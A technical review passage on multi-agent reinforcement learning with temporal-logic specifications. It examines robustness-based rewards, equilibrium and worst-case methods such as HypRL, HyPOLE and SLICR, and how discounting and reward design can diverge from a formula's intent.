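*A Policy Search Method For Temporal Logic Specified Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Li, Ma and Belta, 2017) gives the example of a number that must eventually lie between 5 and 10. On the trace 11, 6, 7, the values at the three steps are −1, 1 and 2, because 11 is outside the range by 1, 6 is inside it by 1, and 7 is inside it by 2. "Eventually" takes the largest of these, so the robustness of the trace is 2.

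For the wildfire task, Hsu and colleagues measure distance in steps along the grid. Reaching a cell has the value 1 minus the distance to it, and staying in range has the value 3 minus the distance between the agents. Suppose the firefighter must reach c, the medic must reach g, and they must always stay in range:

| Step | Firefighter | Medic | Firefighter reaches c | Medic reaches g | In range |
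|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | a | a | −1 | −1 | 3 |
| 1 | b | d | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | c | g | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Whole run | | | Largest: 1 | Largest: 1 | Smallest: −1 |

"And" takes the smallest of the three results, so the run has a robustness of −1. Both agents reached their cells, but they ended four cells apart. At every step, HypRL calculates the robustness of the run so far and uses it as the reward, so agents receive feedback long before they finish the task.

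### Where robustness departs from the intent

Because "and" takes the minimum, the reward reflects only the least satisfied requirement. Suppose that on a larger grid the firefighter has never come closer than four cells to the last fire, so the firefighter's requirement has a value of −3. If the medic rescues a victim, the value of the rescue requirement may rise from −2 to 1, but the total stays at −3. A hand-written reward would have given some credit for the rescue.

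An early mistake can hide progress for the rest of a run. Once the agents in the table have been four cells apart, the score for the range requirement can never rise above −1, and neither can the total. A team that goes on to complete both rescues may therefore earn no more than one that nearly completes them.

Li and colleagues use a smoother version of the minimum that responds to every requirement:

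$$\min(x_1,\ldots,x_n) \approx -\frac{1}{\beta}\log\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{-\beta x_i}$$

The algorithm needs a smooth approximation of the minimum because it follows the slope of the robustness function, and an exact minimum has corners where the slope is undefined. The setting $\beta$ controls how closely the approximation matches the minimum. With $\beta = 1$, three requirements that each have a value of 0.1 get a combined value of about −1.0, which wrongly suggests a violation. With $\beta = 20$, the result is about 0.05, which has the right sign, but the function behaves much more like the ordinary minimum and again hides most progress.

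Averaging over runs creates a different problem. Li and colleagues search for the policy with the highest expected robustness, which may not be the one most likely to satisfy the formula. Suppose policy A satisfies it in 70 per cent of runs with a robustness of 2 and fails in the rest with −1, while policy B always satisfies it with 0.1:

$$\text{A: } 0.7 \times 2 + 0.3 \times (-1) = 1.1 \qquad\qquad \text{B: } 1 \times 0.1 = 0.1$$

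Training on robustness favours A, although B never fails. A designer who wanted a medic to stay out of burning cells would choose B. HypRL can have the same problem because it maximises a discounted sum of robustness values. Hsu and colleagues prove that its optimal policies also maximise the chance of satisfying the formula, but their proof treats the formula as satisfied only when robustness approaches its maximum, although any positive value is enough. Rewarding only the sign of the robustness at the end of a run would rank B above A, but would give untrained agents as little guidance as a reward of 1 for success.

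Designers still choose the measurements and thresholds by hand, and these choices can add requirements that the formula does not contain. In HypRL's wildfire task, being at cell i has the value 1 minus the distance to i, so *not* being there has the value of the distance minus 1, which is zero when the medic is in a neighbouring cell. The formula only forbids the medic from entering a burning cell until the firefighter has put out the fire. Applied literally, though, the rules reward the medic for staying at least two cells away until then.

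The effect is large enough to reverse the ranking of the two wildfire plans. Both satisfy the formula, and neither takes the agents out of range:

| Plan | Range requirement | Lowest value of "medic not at i" before the fire at i is out | Robustness of the whole formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighter a–b–c–f–i, medic paces between a and d | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Earlier rescues | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In the second plan, the medic passes through h and f, both next to the fire at i, so the run scores zero. The pacing plan, which Hsu and colleagues present as the unwanted result of a hand-written reward, gets the highest possible score. If the run continues after the work is done, the pacing pair collects another 1 at every step and the other pair collects nothing.

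A designer could fix this case by measuring distance differently, but would first have to notice it. Thresholds can also serve as weights. Rafieioskouei and colleagues suggest setting different thresholds for different parts of a formula to show which parts matter more.

### Time limits and traffic jams

Signal temporal logic (STL) uses the same kind of robustness but attaches time limits to the operators, so a designer can, for example, require a car to reach its destination within 100 steps. It suits continuous quantities such as speed and position. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Guided by Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) used STL to train several agents at once, each with its own formula.

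In the main example, broken-down vehicles block three lanes of a road, and three autonomous cars must pass through the one lane still open. Each car must keep a safe distance, reach its destination, stop before the narrow stretch and wait there for less than a set time. The safe distance depends on the difference in speed between the cars as well as the gap between them. The reward uses only the recent part of the run, which makes it easier to connect a change in robustness with the actions that caused it.

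Wang and colleagues did not combine the requirements with a minimum in their experiments. Car $i$'s reward was a weighted sum of the robustness values of its separate formulas:

$$r_i = \sum_j c_j\,\rho(\varphi_{ij}) + b$$

The designer chooses the weights $c_j$ and the constant $b$. Progress on one requirement now counts even when another is going badly, but the agents can again make up for violating one requirement by doing well on another. With equal weights, a value of 2 for reaching the destination outweighs a value of −1 for driving too close to another car.

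Agents trained this way had higher returns and a higher safety rate than agents trained on commonly used task rewards. But Wang and colleagues calculated both groups' returns with the STL reward, which only the first group had trained on. Their method also includes a shield, a filter that replaces unsafe actions, so the gain in safety cannot be credited to the reward alone.

### HypRL in practice

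Hsu and colleagues combined HypRL with several standard learning algorithms. In their first test, two agents had to reach separate goals on a map without colliding. One comparison used CQ-learning, in which agents first learn separately and then take account of each other where they interact. The table gives averages after 1,000 training episodes for CQ-learning alone, with a shield, and with HypRL.

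| Map | Steps, alone | Steps, shield | Steps, HypRL | Collisions, alone | Collisions, shield | Collisions, HypRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISR | 28.0 | 17.4 | 7.6 | 0.19 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Pentagon | 36.5 | 75.2 | 11.9 | 0.28 | 0 | 0.53 |
| SUNY | 12.0 | 11.5 | 12.5 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| MIT | 41.3 | 33.5 | 23.2 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |

HypRL's agents were much faster on three of the maps, but on two of those they collided more often than agents with no help. The collision differences are small compared with their standard errors, so they may be due to chance. Even so, HypRL clearly did not make collisions rare on every map.

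The robustness rules may explain this. A collision has a value of −1, while an agent that has come no closer than six cells to its goal has a value of −5, so the minimum is −5 with or without the collision. The collision lowers the reward only once both agents have been within a cell of their goals.

These results also provide little evidence about the "there exists" quantifier, because Hsu and colleagues used a "for all, for all" formula while the agents learned separately and switched to the "there exists" form only for the joint phase. In a second comparison, which used the DQN algorithm, HypRL's agents reached their goals more often than agents with a hand-written reward and needed fewer episodes to learn to avoid collisions.

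**Deep Sea Treasure.** This task originally has one submarine that balances treasure against time. Hsu and colleagues divided it between a treasure collector and a driver with a step limit, and required both to be in the same cell at every step. HypRL's agents collected more treasure than agents with the standard reward for this task, to which Hsu and colleagues had added a penalty for separating. In one comparison using PPO, the average total rose from 3.2 to 24.0. A further test measured how many steps each pair took to collect more than 30 units:

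| Algorithm | Training episodes | Hand-written reward | HypRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 500 | 268.0 | 71.6 |
| PPO | 1,000 | 39.8 | 183.5 |
| DQN | 500 | 926.3 | 155.4 |
| DQN | 1,000 | 997.2 | 339.9 |

HypRL was faster in three of the four cases, but with both algorithms it took more than twice as many steps after 1,000 episodes as after 500. With PPO, the hand-written reward overtook it by a wide margin, so a designer who stopped at 500 episodes would have chosen the wrong reward for a longer run.

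In a test of fairness, two agents on a 4 by 4 grid had to share one resource. The formula required each agent to keep returning to the resource and their totals to differ by less than 10, a threshold the designer sets. By the end of training with HypRL, each agent used the resource about 40 to 45 times in 100 steps, close to the ideal of 50, and the gap between them had almost vanished. Agents trained with one of four hand-written rewards reached the ideal average but shared the resource unequally, while those trained with the other three shared it better but still did worse than with HypRL.

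This formula has the "for all, for all" form, so the gain cannot come from letting one agent's path depend on the other's. It also uses $\mathsf{G}\,\mathsf{F}$ ("again and again"), which on a finite trace depends only on the last step. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge this is odd, but argue that the robustness version still encourages frequent visits. That is plausible because HypRL recalculates the reward at every step, so each step becomes the last one when its reward is calculated.

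On the 3 by 3 wildfire grid, HypRL's agents took an average of 18.9 steps to put out the fires and 143.6 to rescue the victims. Agents trained with the better hand-written reward took 33.4 and 787.0. HypRL's agents were much faster, but still far slower than the six-step plan.

The result on the 5 by 5 grid is less clear. HypRL took 59.5 steps to put out the fires and 8,057.5 to rescue the victims. The only hand-written reward in the main comparison gives more for a rescue than for a fire, and HypRL was faster on both goals, though only narrowly on the fires. The appendix reports the opposite weighting, which was faster than HypRL on both, at 31.2 and 7,057.8 steps, although the difference in rescue times is within about one standard error. Agents trained with this fire-weighted reward stayed no closer together than agents trained with the rescue-weighted reward, who averaged 4.2 cells apart.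 HypRL's agents averaged 2.1.

HypRL's agents therefore came much closer to respecting the range rule but lost some speed, a trade the designer may well want. They still did not satisfy the rule reliably, since their average distance was above two cells on both grids. Hsu and colleagues report distances and completion times for this task but not the share of runs that satisfied the formula, which is what HypRL is supposed to maximise.

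### When agents cannot see one another

HypRL needs central access to the whole team's observations. HyPOLE, proposed by Rafieioskouei and colleagues, needs this only during training, when the program has access to everything and calculates the robustness of the whole team's run. Afterwards, each agent acts on its own observations, for example in a wildfire where smoke hides everything beyond a short distance.

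This is a problem for the medic's Skolem function, which takes the firefighter's path as input. HyPOLE trains a second neural network to predict that path from the medic's observations and adds the prediction to the input of the medic's policy. The "for all, for all" version has no predictor, and each agent uses only its own history. The proof that HyPOLE finds optimal policies assumes that the predictions are accurate.

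Rafieioskouei and colleagues tested HyPOLE on nine StarCraft battles, five noisier versions with random starting conditions, and four wildfire maps. For StarCraft, they wrote formulas describing tactics, such as concentrating fire on one enemy or moving a medical unit towards badly injured allies. They compared these formulas with the game's usual shaped reward, which combines damage, kills and a bonus for victory. All the formulas in this comparison had the "for all, for all" form.

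The largest improvements came in difficult battles. On the Corridor map, six units face 24 weaker enemies and do best by defending a narrow passage. There, HyPOLE raised the median win rate of the learning algorithm QMIX from under 5 per cent to about 60 per cent. In a noisy battle between two groups of eight marines, QMIX and another algorithm, QTRAN, won up to 25 per cent of games with HyPOLE and none with the ordinary reward.

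HyPOLE did not improve QMIX or QTRAN on a map where five marines face six. On another map, QMIX did worse with HyPOLE than with the ordinary reward for the first 700,000 steps, then did better. On the wildfire maps, teams trained with HyPOLE usually finished sooner than teams trained with any of three hand-written rewards, but on one 5 by 5 map QTRAN did better with two of those rewards than with HyPOLE.

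The two rewards in the StarCraft comparison differ in the knowledge they contain as well as in how they are expressed. The Corridor formula specifies that the agents should hold the passage, while agents trained on the ordinary reward have to discover that tactic themselves. Some of the improvement probably comes from the designer's knowledge of the game, which a hand-written bonus for holding the passage could also have supplied. Temporal logic may still be a convenient way to express such knowledge, but the experiment does not isolate that benefit.

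In a separate comparison of quantifiers, on a map with a medical unit, changing that unit's quantifier from "for all" to "there exists" raised the win rate with both QMIX and VDN. On an 8 by 8 wildfire map, VDN settled on a good policy after about 500,000 steps instead of 800,000. The gain on a harder StarCraft map was slight.

The "there exists" version also adds the predictor, so these gains may come from better information about teammates rather than from the formula. Rafieioskouei and colleagues did not test the predictor with the ordinary shaped reward, which would have helped to separate the two effects. The extra network also slows training. Over a million steps on one map, training took 62 per cent longer than with the ordinary reward, compared with about 7 per cent longer for the "for all, for all" version.

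In one test, the choice of formula mattered more than either quantifier. When Rafieioskouei and colleagues removed the part of the concentrated-fire formula that encouraged agents to damage enemies, the win rate fell almost to zero. They describe writing precise formulas as the main challenge in using HyPOLE, and recommend ordinary rewards for tasks in which the agents' goals are independent or the requirements do not involve time.

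## What can be specified when agents have different goals?

The firefighter and the medic share one formula, so a run that satisfies it is a success for both. Suppose instead that one agent guards a site and another tries to reach it. The guard's formula is $\mathsf{G}\,\neg\mathit{reached}$ and the intruder's is $\mathsf{F}\,\mathit{reached}$. Joining them with "and" gives a formula that is false on every run. The sum of the two satisfaction probabilities is always 1, because exactly one formula is true on each run. With either objective, every joint policy scores the same, so the agents have nothing to learn.

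Each agent therefore needs its own formula. But the guard's chance of success depends on how the intruder behaves, so the designer also has to decide what to assume about the intruder. The learning problem differs depending on whether the designer assumes that the intruder pursues its own goal sensibly, does whatever harms the guard most, or behaves in a way the guard can recognise and respond to.

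### Equilibria that serve most agents

If every agent pursues its own formula, a natural target is a Nash equilibrium in which an agent's payoff is the probability that its formula is true. Because some equilibria are bad for everyone, Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Specification-Guided Learning of Nash Equilibria with High Social Welfare*, look for one with a high average payoff:

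$$\text{welfare}(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \Pr\nolimits^{\pi}(\varphi_i)$$

They allow a small tolerance, $\varepsilon$. In an $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium, no agent can raise its own probability by more than $\varepsilon$ if it alone changes its policy.

Their main example has four cars at a crossing. The blue, green and orange cars approach along one road, with blue in front, and the black car approaches along the other. Black's goal is to cross before green and orange, while the other three have the goal of crossing before black, so at most three cars can succeed. Blue must also stay a car length ahead of green and orange, and no car may crash.

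The method searches for a joint policy as follows:

1. For every group of agents, the program lists the sequences of steps by which all the group's members could complete their tasks. It trains the agents to cooperate on each step, then chains the steps into joint policies.
2. It ranks these policies by welfare.
3. Starting with the best, it checks whether any agent would gain by breaking away. For each agent, it solves a two-player game in which that agent tries to succeed and all the others unite to stop it.
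4. It returns the first policy from which no agent can gain more than $\varepsilon$, along with "punishment strategies" that the others follow if someone deviates.

At the crossing, the program first considers a plan in which every car succeeds except black, which has to wait. Because blue keeps its distance, it always leaves a gap behind it that black can drive through. The other cars cannot prevent this, so the program rejects the plan. It eventually returns an equilibrium in which blue and black succeed.

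Jothimurugan and colleagues prove that, with high probability, any policy the program returns is an $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium, but not that it has the highest welfare. The program also needs a simulator that can restart from any state already visited, and the number of candidate plans can grow exponentially with the number of agents.

On five sets of formulas, they compared the method with two others. One estimates the environment's transition probabilities and picks the best equilibrium separately at each step. The other trains the agents in parallel, each with its own reward machine, as Neary and colleagues do. The table shows average welfare.

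| Cars | Enumerate and check | Best equilibrium at each step | Parallel learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.18 |
| 3, other formulas | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.23 |
| 4, as described above | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.11 |
| 4, blue need not keep its distance | 0.55 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 0.58 | 0.05 | Timed out |

The 0.98 covers only the four runs out of ten that finished within 24 hours. The parallel learners did not reach equilibria. In each set of formulas they completed, some car could have changed its policy and raised its chance of success by between 0.20 and 0.51.

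If blue doesn't have to keep its distance, there is a better equilibrium than the one the program found. Blue can wait in the middle of the crossing until green and orange catch up, which closes the gap and lets all three succeed. The program never generated this plan because it builds candidates only from the steps in the formulas, and no formula mentions waiting for another car.

When agents punish a deviator, they minimise its chance of success and ignore their own formulas. A designer who controls all the cars can program them to carry out this threat, but a car that optimises only its own journey might not do so.

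### A threshold for a chosen agent

The average success rate across agents can be high even if one agent never succeeds. Adalat and colleagues give each agent a formula and a threshold, such as "true in at least 40 per cent of runs". They choose one agent and look for an equilibrium, with a tolerance of 0.05, at which that agent meets its threshold. The other agents try to satisfy their own formulas but need not meet their thresholds.

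Adalat and colleagues consider games with finitely many states and actions, a time limit and full observation. These games always have an equilibrium, but possibly none that meets the threshold. In one of them, a guard has to catch an intruder with probability at least 0.3, and the intruder has to avoid being caught. They calculated that the guard succeeds with probability 0.13 if both play as well as possible. If the guard's probability of success were above 0.18, the intruder could gain more than the tolerance of 0.05 by switching to its best strategy, so the joint policy would not count as an equilibrium. Training therefore cannot produce an equilibrium in which the guard reaches 0.3. The designer has to lower the threshold or change the game, perhaps by making the guard faster.

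The table gives the thresholds and results for all eight games, with the guard listed first in the pursuit and capture games. The probabilities are averages over five training runs. The last column is the estimated gain from deviating, summed over the agents.

| Game | What each agent's formula requires | Thresholds | Measured probabilities | Gains found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pursuit, one intruder | Guard: goal never reached. Intruder: reach it without a collision | 0.1, 0.75 | 0.979, 0.020 | 0.000 |
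| Pursuit, two intruders | The same | 0.5, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.011, 0.975, 0.975 | 0.008 |
| Capture, one intruder | Guard: catch an intruder. Intruder: avoid the guard and all collisions | 0.3, 0.5 | 0.000, 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Capture, two intruders | The same | 0.05, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.030, 0.969, 0.969 | 0.002 |
| Coins | Collect a coin of one's own colour before one of the other's | 0.4, 0.4 | 0.507, 0.503 | 0.044 |
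| Stag Hunt | Both choose "stag" twice in a row, then always match | 0.9, 0.9 | 1.000, 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Harvest | Collect an apple and never get zapped | 0.8, 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.817, 0.608, 0.001, 0.005 | 0.206 |
| Territory | Be the first to claim a resource alone | 0.25, 0.2 | 0.923, 0.054 | 0.031 |

Every agent's average reached its threshold only in Coins and Stag Hunt. In the pursuit game with two intruders, a designer who cared about the guard would have a policy that works about 1 per cent of the time.

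**Confidence bounds.** To check a threshold, Adalat and colleagues run each trained joint policy 1,000 more times. If $\hat{p}$ is the share of $N$ runs that satisfy the formula, the true probability lies within

$$\hat{p} \pm \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2N}}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. For 1,000 runs and 95 per cent confidence, the margin is 0.043. They certify a threshold only if the lower end of the range reaches it. A Coins player with a measured rate of 0.503 has a lower bound of 0.460, comfortably above 0.4. A Harvest player with a rate of 0.817 has a lower bound of 0.774, which leaves it unclear whether the player meets its threshold of 0.8. Settling such a close case would take about 6,400 runs.

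**Profitable deviations.** Checking for an equilibrium is harder because it requires searching over everything an agent might do instead. Adalat and colleagues freeze all but one agent, train that agent for a limited time on its own formula, and record any gain. They repeat this for each agent and add up the gains. If the total exceeds 0.05, they train the original joint policy for up to 25 per cent longer.

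Adalat and colleagues acknowledge that a low total doesn't prove the agents are at an equilibrium. The search can miss a good deviation, and in Coins, Harvest and Territory they measured each gain over only 32 episodes. With two agents, that gives a margin of error of about 0.52, ten times the tolerance.

In their capture game with one intruder, the search seems to have missed a better strategy for the guard. The trained guard caught the intruder in practically none of the runs, but a guard that plays as well as possible succeeds with probability 0.13 against any intruder. The trained guard could therefore have gained about 0.13 by changing its strategy, whereas the search found a gain of zero.

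Learners may also settle on an equilibrium that fails a threshold when another equilibrium would meet it. Nash-Q, one of the algorithms, computes an equilibrium at each state and, when it finds several, selects the one with the highest total value. If two agents both have a threshold of 0.5, it selects probabilities of 0.95 and 0.35 (total 1.30) over 0.6 and 0.6 (total 1.20), even though only the second pair meets both thresholds. Nash-Q finished within the 96-hour limit only in Stag Hunt.

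### Planning for the worst opponent

A designer who doubts that the other agents are rational can require a strategy that works whatever they do. The logic ATL, which Varricchione and colleagues used for a whole team, can also express this requirement. When the group $A$ in $\langle\langle A \rangle\rangle\,\varphi$ excludes some agents, the group's strategy must work against everything those agents might do.

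Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Optimal Strategies for Temporal Tasks in Stochastic Games*, learn such strategies for a controller that takes turns with an adversary. The controller's strategy $\mu$ should maximise the lowest satisfaction probability that any adversary strategy $\nu$ can cause:

$$\max_{\mu}\,\min_{\nu}\;\Pr\nolimits^{\mu,\nu}(\varphi)$$

The adversary can represent a hostile agent or disturbances in the environment. In one set of tests, it could make a robot slip sideways on one move in five.

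Tasks that never end need a different automaton when there is an adversary. Almanac's automaton guesses when an agent has settled at base for good, and an adversary that sees the guess could push the agent out. Bozkurt and colleagues use a parity automaton, which does not guess. Each of its moves has a number, and it accepts a trace if the largest number that keeps recurring is odd. For "settle at base", a step at base could have the number 1 and a step elsewhere the number 2. An agent that keeps leaving makes 2 recur, so the automaton rejects the trace.

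The rewards depend on the numbers. With one choice of settings, a step at base earns 0.0001 and multiplies all later rewards by 0.9999, while a step elsewhere earns nothing and multiplies them by 0.99. A run that stays at base forever earns a total of 1, and a run that leaves on every other step earns about 0.01. The total therefore approximates the formula's truth value, which is 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false.

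The controller learns with minimax-Q, an algorithm that assumes the controller takes its best action on its turns and the adversary takes the most damaging action on its own. Bozkurt and colleagues prove that minimax-Q converges to the strategy with the best worst-case outcome if the discounting is weak enough. How weak it must be depends on the game, as it does for Almanac.

In one of their examples, the best worst-case strategy is one that few designers would want. A robot must eventually stay at a charging station forever. It can take a safe route there, or a route with a 10 per cent chance of getting stuck at the charger. The adversary can move the robot out of the charger unless the robot is stuck. The worst-case probability of satisfying the formula is therefore 0 for the safe route and 0.1 for the other, so the best strategy is to take the route where the robot might get stuck.

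### One plan for every opponent, or a reply to each

Strategy logic lets a designer say which strategies may depend on which others. It uses the same quantifiers as HyperLTL but applies them to strategies instead of traces. *SLICR* (Rafieioskouei, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) introduces it with the example of a ship and a pirate on a 3 by 3 grid, laid out like the wildfire grid. The ship starts at b and must reach h without sharing a cell with the pirate, who starts at e. Neither can move directly between b and e or between e and h, so the ship has to go around by the left or the right.

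| Pirate | Ship goes left: b–a–d–g–h | Ship goes right: b–c–f–i–h |
|---|---|---|
| Waits at d | Caught | Safe |
| Waits at f | Safe | Caught |
| Stays at e | Safe | Safe |

Let $\psi$ be the ship's requirement. Two formulas differ only in the order of their quantifiers:

$$\exists y\,\forall x\;(\text{ship}, y)(\text{pirate}, x)\,\psi \qquad\qquad \forall x\,\exists y\;(\text{pirate}, x)(\text{ship}, y)\,\psi$$

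The left-hand formula means that the ship has one strategy that works against every pirate. It is false because, for any route the ship takes, some pirate waits on that route. The right-hand formula means that for every pirate, the ship has some strategy that works. In the table, the ship can go right if the pirate waits at d and left if the pirate waits at f.

Rafieioskouei and colleagues score a rule for choosing a ship's replies to pirate strategies by the share of those strategies it beats. In their example with four pirate strategies, the first rule sends the ship left when the pirate waits at d. That reply fails and the other three work, so the rule scores 0.75. Changing that reply to one that works raises the score to 1.

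But the ship sees only its own cell. It cannot tell a pirate at d from a pirate at f until it is caught, so it cannot know which reply is right. The formula is true because a suitable reply exists, just as a HyperLTL formula can be true because the medic has a suitable path, even if the medic could find it only with foresight. Without a lookout, the ship's best option against these two pirates is to pick a side at random, which gets it through half the time.

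### How SLICR recognises opponents

Rafieioskouei and colleagues' learning method, SLICR, tries to identify opponents from what an agent can observe. A neural network called an encoder summarises the agent's own observations and actions so far as 32 numbers. During training, other networks use this summary to reconstruct the opponents' current observations and actions and to predict their next five actions, so the encoder learns to keep information that helps with these tasks. The agent's policy receives the summary as an extra input, and the reward is the robustness of the run so far, as in HypRL.

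SLICR also discards training experience with opponents that pick every action at random, which Rafieioskouei and colleagues call irrational. A classifier learns to spot these opponents before the main training. When half the opponents in Predator-Prey were random, the filter improved the main score by about 100 on average, where typical scores were between 2,000 and 3,000. This definition of irrationality is narrow, so an opponent that consistently pursues a foolish plan would probably pass the filter.

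"For all strategies" is a weaker condition in practice than in the formula, because the agents train against a limited pool of opponents and the objective is the average result over that pool. A policy that always beats three opponents and never beats a fourth has an average win rate of 75 per cent, so it ranks above one that beats each of the four 70 per cent of the time. A designer concerned with the worst case would prefer the second policy.

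Rafieioskouei and colleagues tested SLICR against familiar and new opponents, and compared it with LIAM, an earlier method that also models opponents but learns from an ordinary reward.

- **Predator-Prey:** The prey's formula requires it to be in contact with exactly one of three predators. Over 100 episodes, SLICR's prey made up to 400 more such contacts than LIAM's with familiar predators and up to 200 more with new ones.
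- **Google Research Football:** An attacker runs from midfield and tries to score. With two defenders ahead and three behind, SLICR scored up to 30 more goals per 100 episodes against familiar teams and 35 more against new ones. With four defenders ahead, the gain fell to 10.
- **SMAC-HARD:** In this version of the StarCraft test, the enemy units also follow learned strategies. With three ranged units against three melee units, SLICR won every battle against familiar opponents and LIAM won about 40 per cent. Against new opponents, SLICR won about 90 per cent and LIAM rarely won.

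Only part of this advantage comes from the formula. When SLICR used the ordinary reward in the last of these battles, its win rate against new opponents was up to 35 percentage points lower, so much of the 90-point gap comes from the rest of the method. In the football task with all five defenders behind, the ordinary reward did better than the formula against new teams for most of training.

In a further comparison, the requirement stayed the same but the order of the quantifiers changed. The "one plan" version has no encoder. Each cell gives the median result with familiar opponents, then with new ones.

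| Task | Reply to each opponent | One plan for all |
|---|---|---|
| Predator-Prey, contacts | 2,765 / 2,749 | 2,239 / 2,369 |
| Football, all defenders behind, goals | 47 / 37 | 12 / 14 |
| Football, two defenders ahead, goals | 40 / 44 | 24 / 12 |
| StarCraft, 3 marines each, wins | 99% / 89% | 96% / 87% |
| StarCraft, mixed teams of 5, wins | 98% / 98% | 98% / 92% |
| StarCraft, 3 ranged against 3 melee, wins | 100% / 86% | 98% / 87% |

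The "reply" version did much better in football and only slightly better, if at all, in StarCraft. These results don't really test the two formulas, because the "reply" policy is itself a single strategy for all opponents. A strategy in this logic is a rule that chooses actions from everything the agent has observed, and once training ends, the encoder's summary depends only on those observations. The policy's advantage must come from how it learns, since it has extra prediction tasks and a larger network, about twice the size in football.

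### Choosing an assumption

The three approaches can recommend different actions in the same situation. Suppose a delivery robot can take a short corridor or a long detour. Another robot may be in the corridor, and could either let it pass or block it. The numbers are the chances of delivering on time:

| Plan | Other robot gives way | Other robot blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 0.95 | 0 |
| Detour | 0.60 | 0.60 |
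| Corridor if the other robot gives way, otherwise detour | 0.95 | 0.60 |

A worst-case method chooses the detour, even if blocking would make the other robot miss its own delivery. An equilibrium method can choose the corridor, because a rational robot has no reason to block. But a faulty or malicious robot may block anyway, and the equilibrium doesn't protect against that. Replying to the other robot looks best in both columns if the delivery robot can tell which kind it faces before it enters the corridor. Otherwise, it can choose only between the first two plans.

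The worst-case plan is suitable when a single failure would do serious harm or the designer expects attacks. Equilibria are more useful when the designer knows the other agents' goals and has reason to think they will pursue them. The designer must also expect all the agents to settle on the same equilibrium, which is easiest to arrange when one party trains them all.

### Whose intent is it?

A team formula expresses the intent of whoever designed the team. When agents have different owners, each formula can express only one owner's intent, and somebody still has to decide whose success matters more. Jothimurugan and colleagues describe the user of their method as a social planner, who wants the system as a whole to do well. Their welfare measure counts every agent equally, so three successful cars score higher than two, whichever cars they are, even though the owner of the black car has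 not agreed to that.

One clause in one owner's formula can also determine which of the other cars get through. If the blue car must keep its distance, blue and black get through in the equilibrium that the program found. Without that requirement, blue, green and orange get through in the equilibrium with the highest welfare, but black does not. Blue succeeds either way, so its owner has little reason to consider how the clause affects the others.

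Adalat and colleagues take the side of one agent at a time, which is closer to the situation of an owner who controls a single agent. That owner still has to supply formulas for the other agents. If the owner gets another agent's goal wrong, the learned equilibrium will be for a different game from the one the agents play. The owners could instead state their own goals, but neither method checks whether they are honest, and an owner might gain by declaring a requirement it does not have.

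## What can be guaranteed about the learned behaviour?

A temporal logic formula has an exact meaning, and many of the methods that train agents on formulas come with proofs. Neither fact ensures that trained agents will do what the formula requires. That takes three things:

1. The formula is exact, so anyone can check whether a given run satisfies it.
2. The learning objective is faithful to the formula, so the policies with the highest return are also the ones most likely to satisfy it.
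3. Training finds one of those policies, or one nearly as good, after a realistic amount of experience.

The definition of linear temporal logic (LTL) guarantees only that a specification has an exact meaning. It does not guarantee that an objective is faithful, which depends largely on how the objective treats time, or that training succeeds, which depends on how much agents can learn about their environment in a limited number of steps.

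### Discounting can favour the less reliable policy

Most learning algorithms discount later rewards, which makes speed part of the objective even when the reward formula does not include it. Suppose agents receive a reward of 1 when they complete a task. One policy succeeds in 90 per cent of runs and takes 50 steps, while another succeeds in 80 per cent and takes 10. If the discounting is heavy enough, the second policy has the higher expected return, although it fails more often.

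| Discount factor | Careful policy | Hasty policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | $0.9 \times 0.99^{50} = 0.54$ | $0.8 \times 0.99^{10} = 0.72$ |
| 0.999 | $0.9 \times 0.999^{50} = 0.86$ | $0.8 \times 0.999^{10} = 0.79$ |

With a discount factor of 0.99, the less reliable policy ranks first. The careful policy ranks first at any discount factor above about 0.997, but if it took 500 steps, the discount factor would have to be above about 0.9998. Designers rarely know how many steps the best policy takes before they have found it.

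A time limit removes the problem. Jothimurugan and colleagues give the reward at a fixed step $H$, even if the agents finished earlier, so discounting multiplies every policy's score by the same factor and doesn't change the ranking.

Rewards based on robustness scores can be unfaithful to the specification in a different way, by favouring policies that satisfy it by a wide margin over policies that satisfy it more reliably. *Temporal Behavior Trees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives conditions under which every policy that maximises such a return satisfies the specification, but in environments with randomness the guarantee is only a loose bound.

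### No discount factor works in every environment

*A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) proves that no choice of reward values and discount factor is guaranteed to avoid the problem unless the designer knows something about the environment's transition probabilities. This is true even for a formula as simple as "eventually reach the goal".

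Their counterexample has a start state, a goal, a waiting state and a dead end. At the start, the agent chooses between two actions. The direct action leads to the goal with probability $p$ and otherwise to the dead end. The patient action leads to the waiting state, which the agent leaves for the goal with probability $q$ on each step. If $q$ is above zero, the patient action eventually reaches the goal with probability 1, so it is the best choice whenever $p$ is below 1.

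The proof begins with $p = 1$ and $q = 0$. The direct action then always succeeds and the patient one never does, so a suitable reward must give the direct action a definite lead. If $p$ then falls slightly and $q$ rises very slightly, an agent that takes the patient action waits so long to reach the goal that discounting removes nearly all the effect of its arrival, and its return barely changes. The direct action keeps most of its lead, so the reward still favours it, although only the patient action now reaches the goal with certainty.

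The table shows the returns when $p = 0.95$ and the agent receives 1 on reaching the goal.

| Discount factor | Direct action | Patient action, $q$ = 1 in 10,000 | Patient action, $q$ = 1 in 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.01 | 0.000001 |
| 0.9999 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.0001 |
| 0.999999 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

A discount factor of 0.999999 gives the right order in one environment and the wrong order in the other. However close to 1 the designer sets the discount factor, it fails for some smaller $q$. The proof also covers rewards that depend on the whole history of a run, so a reward machine does not help.

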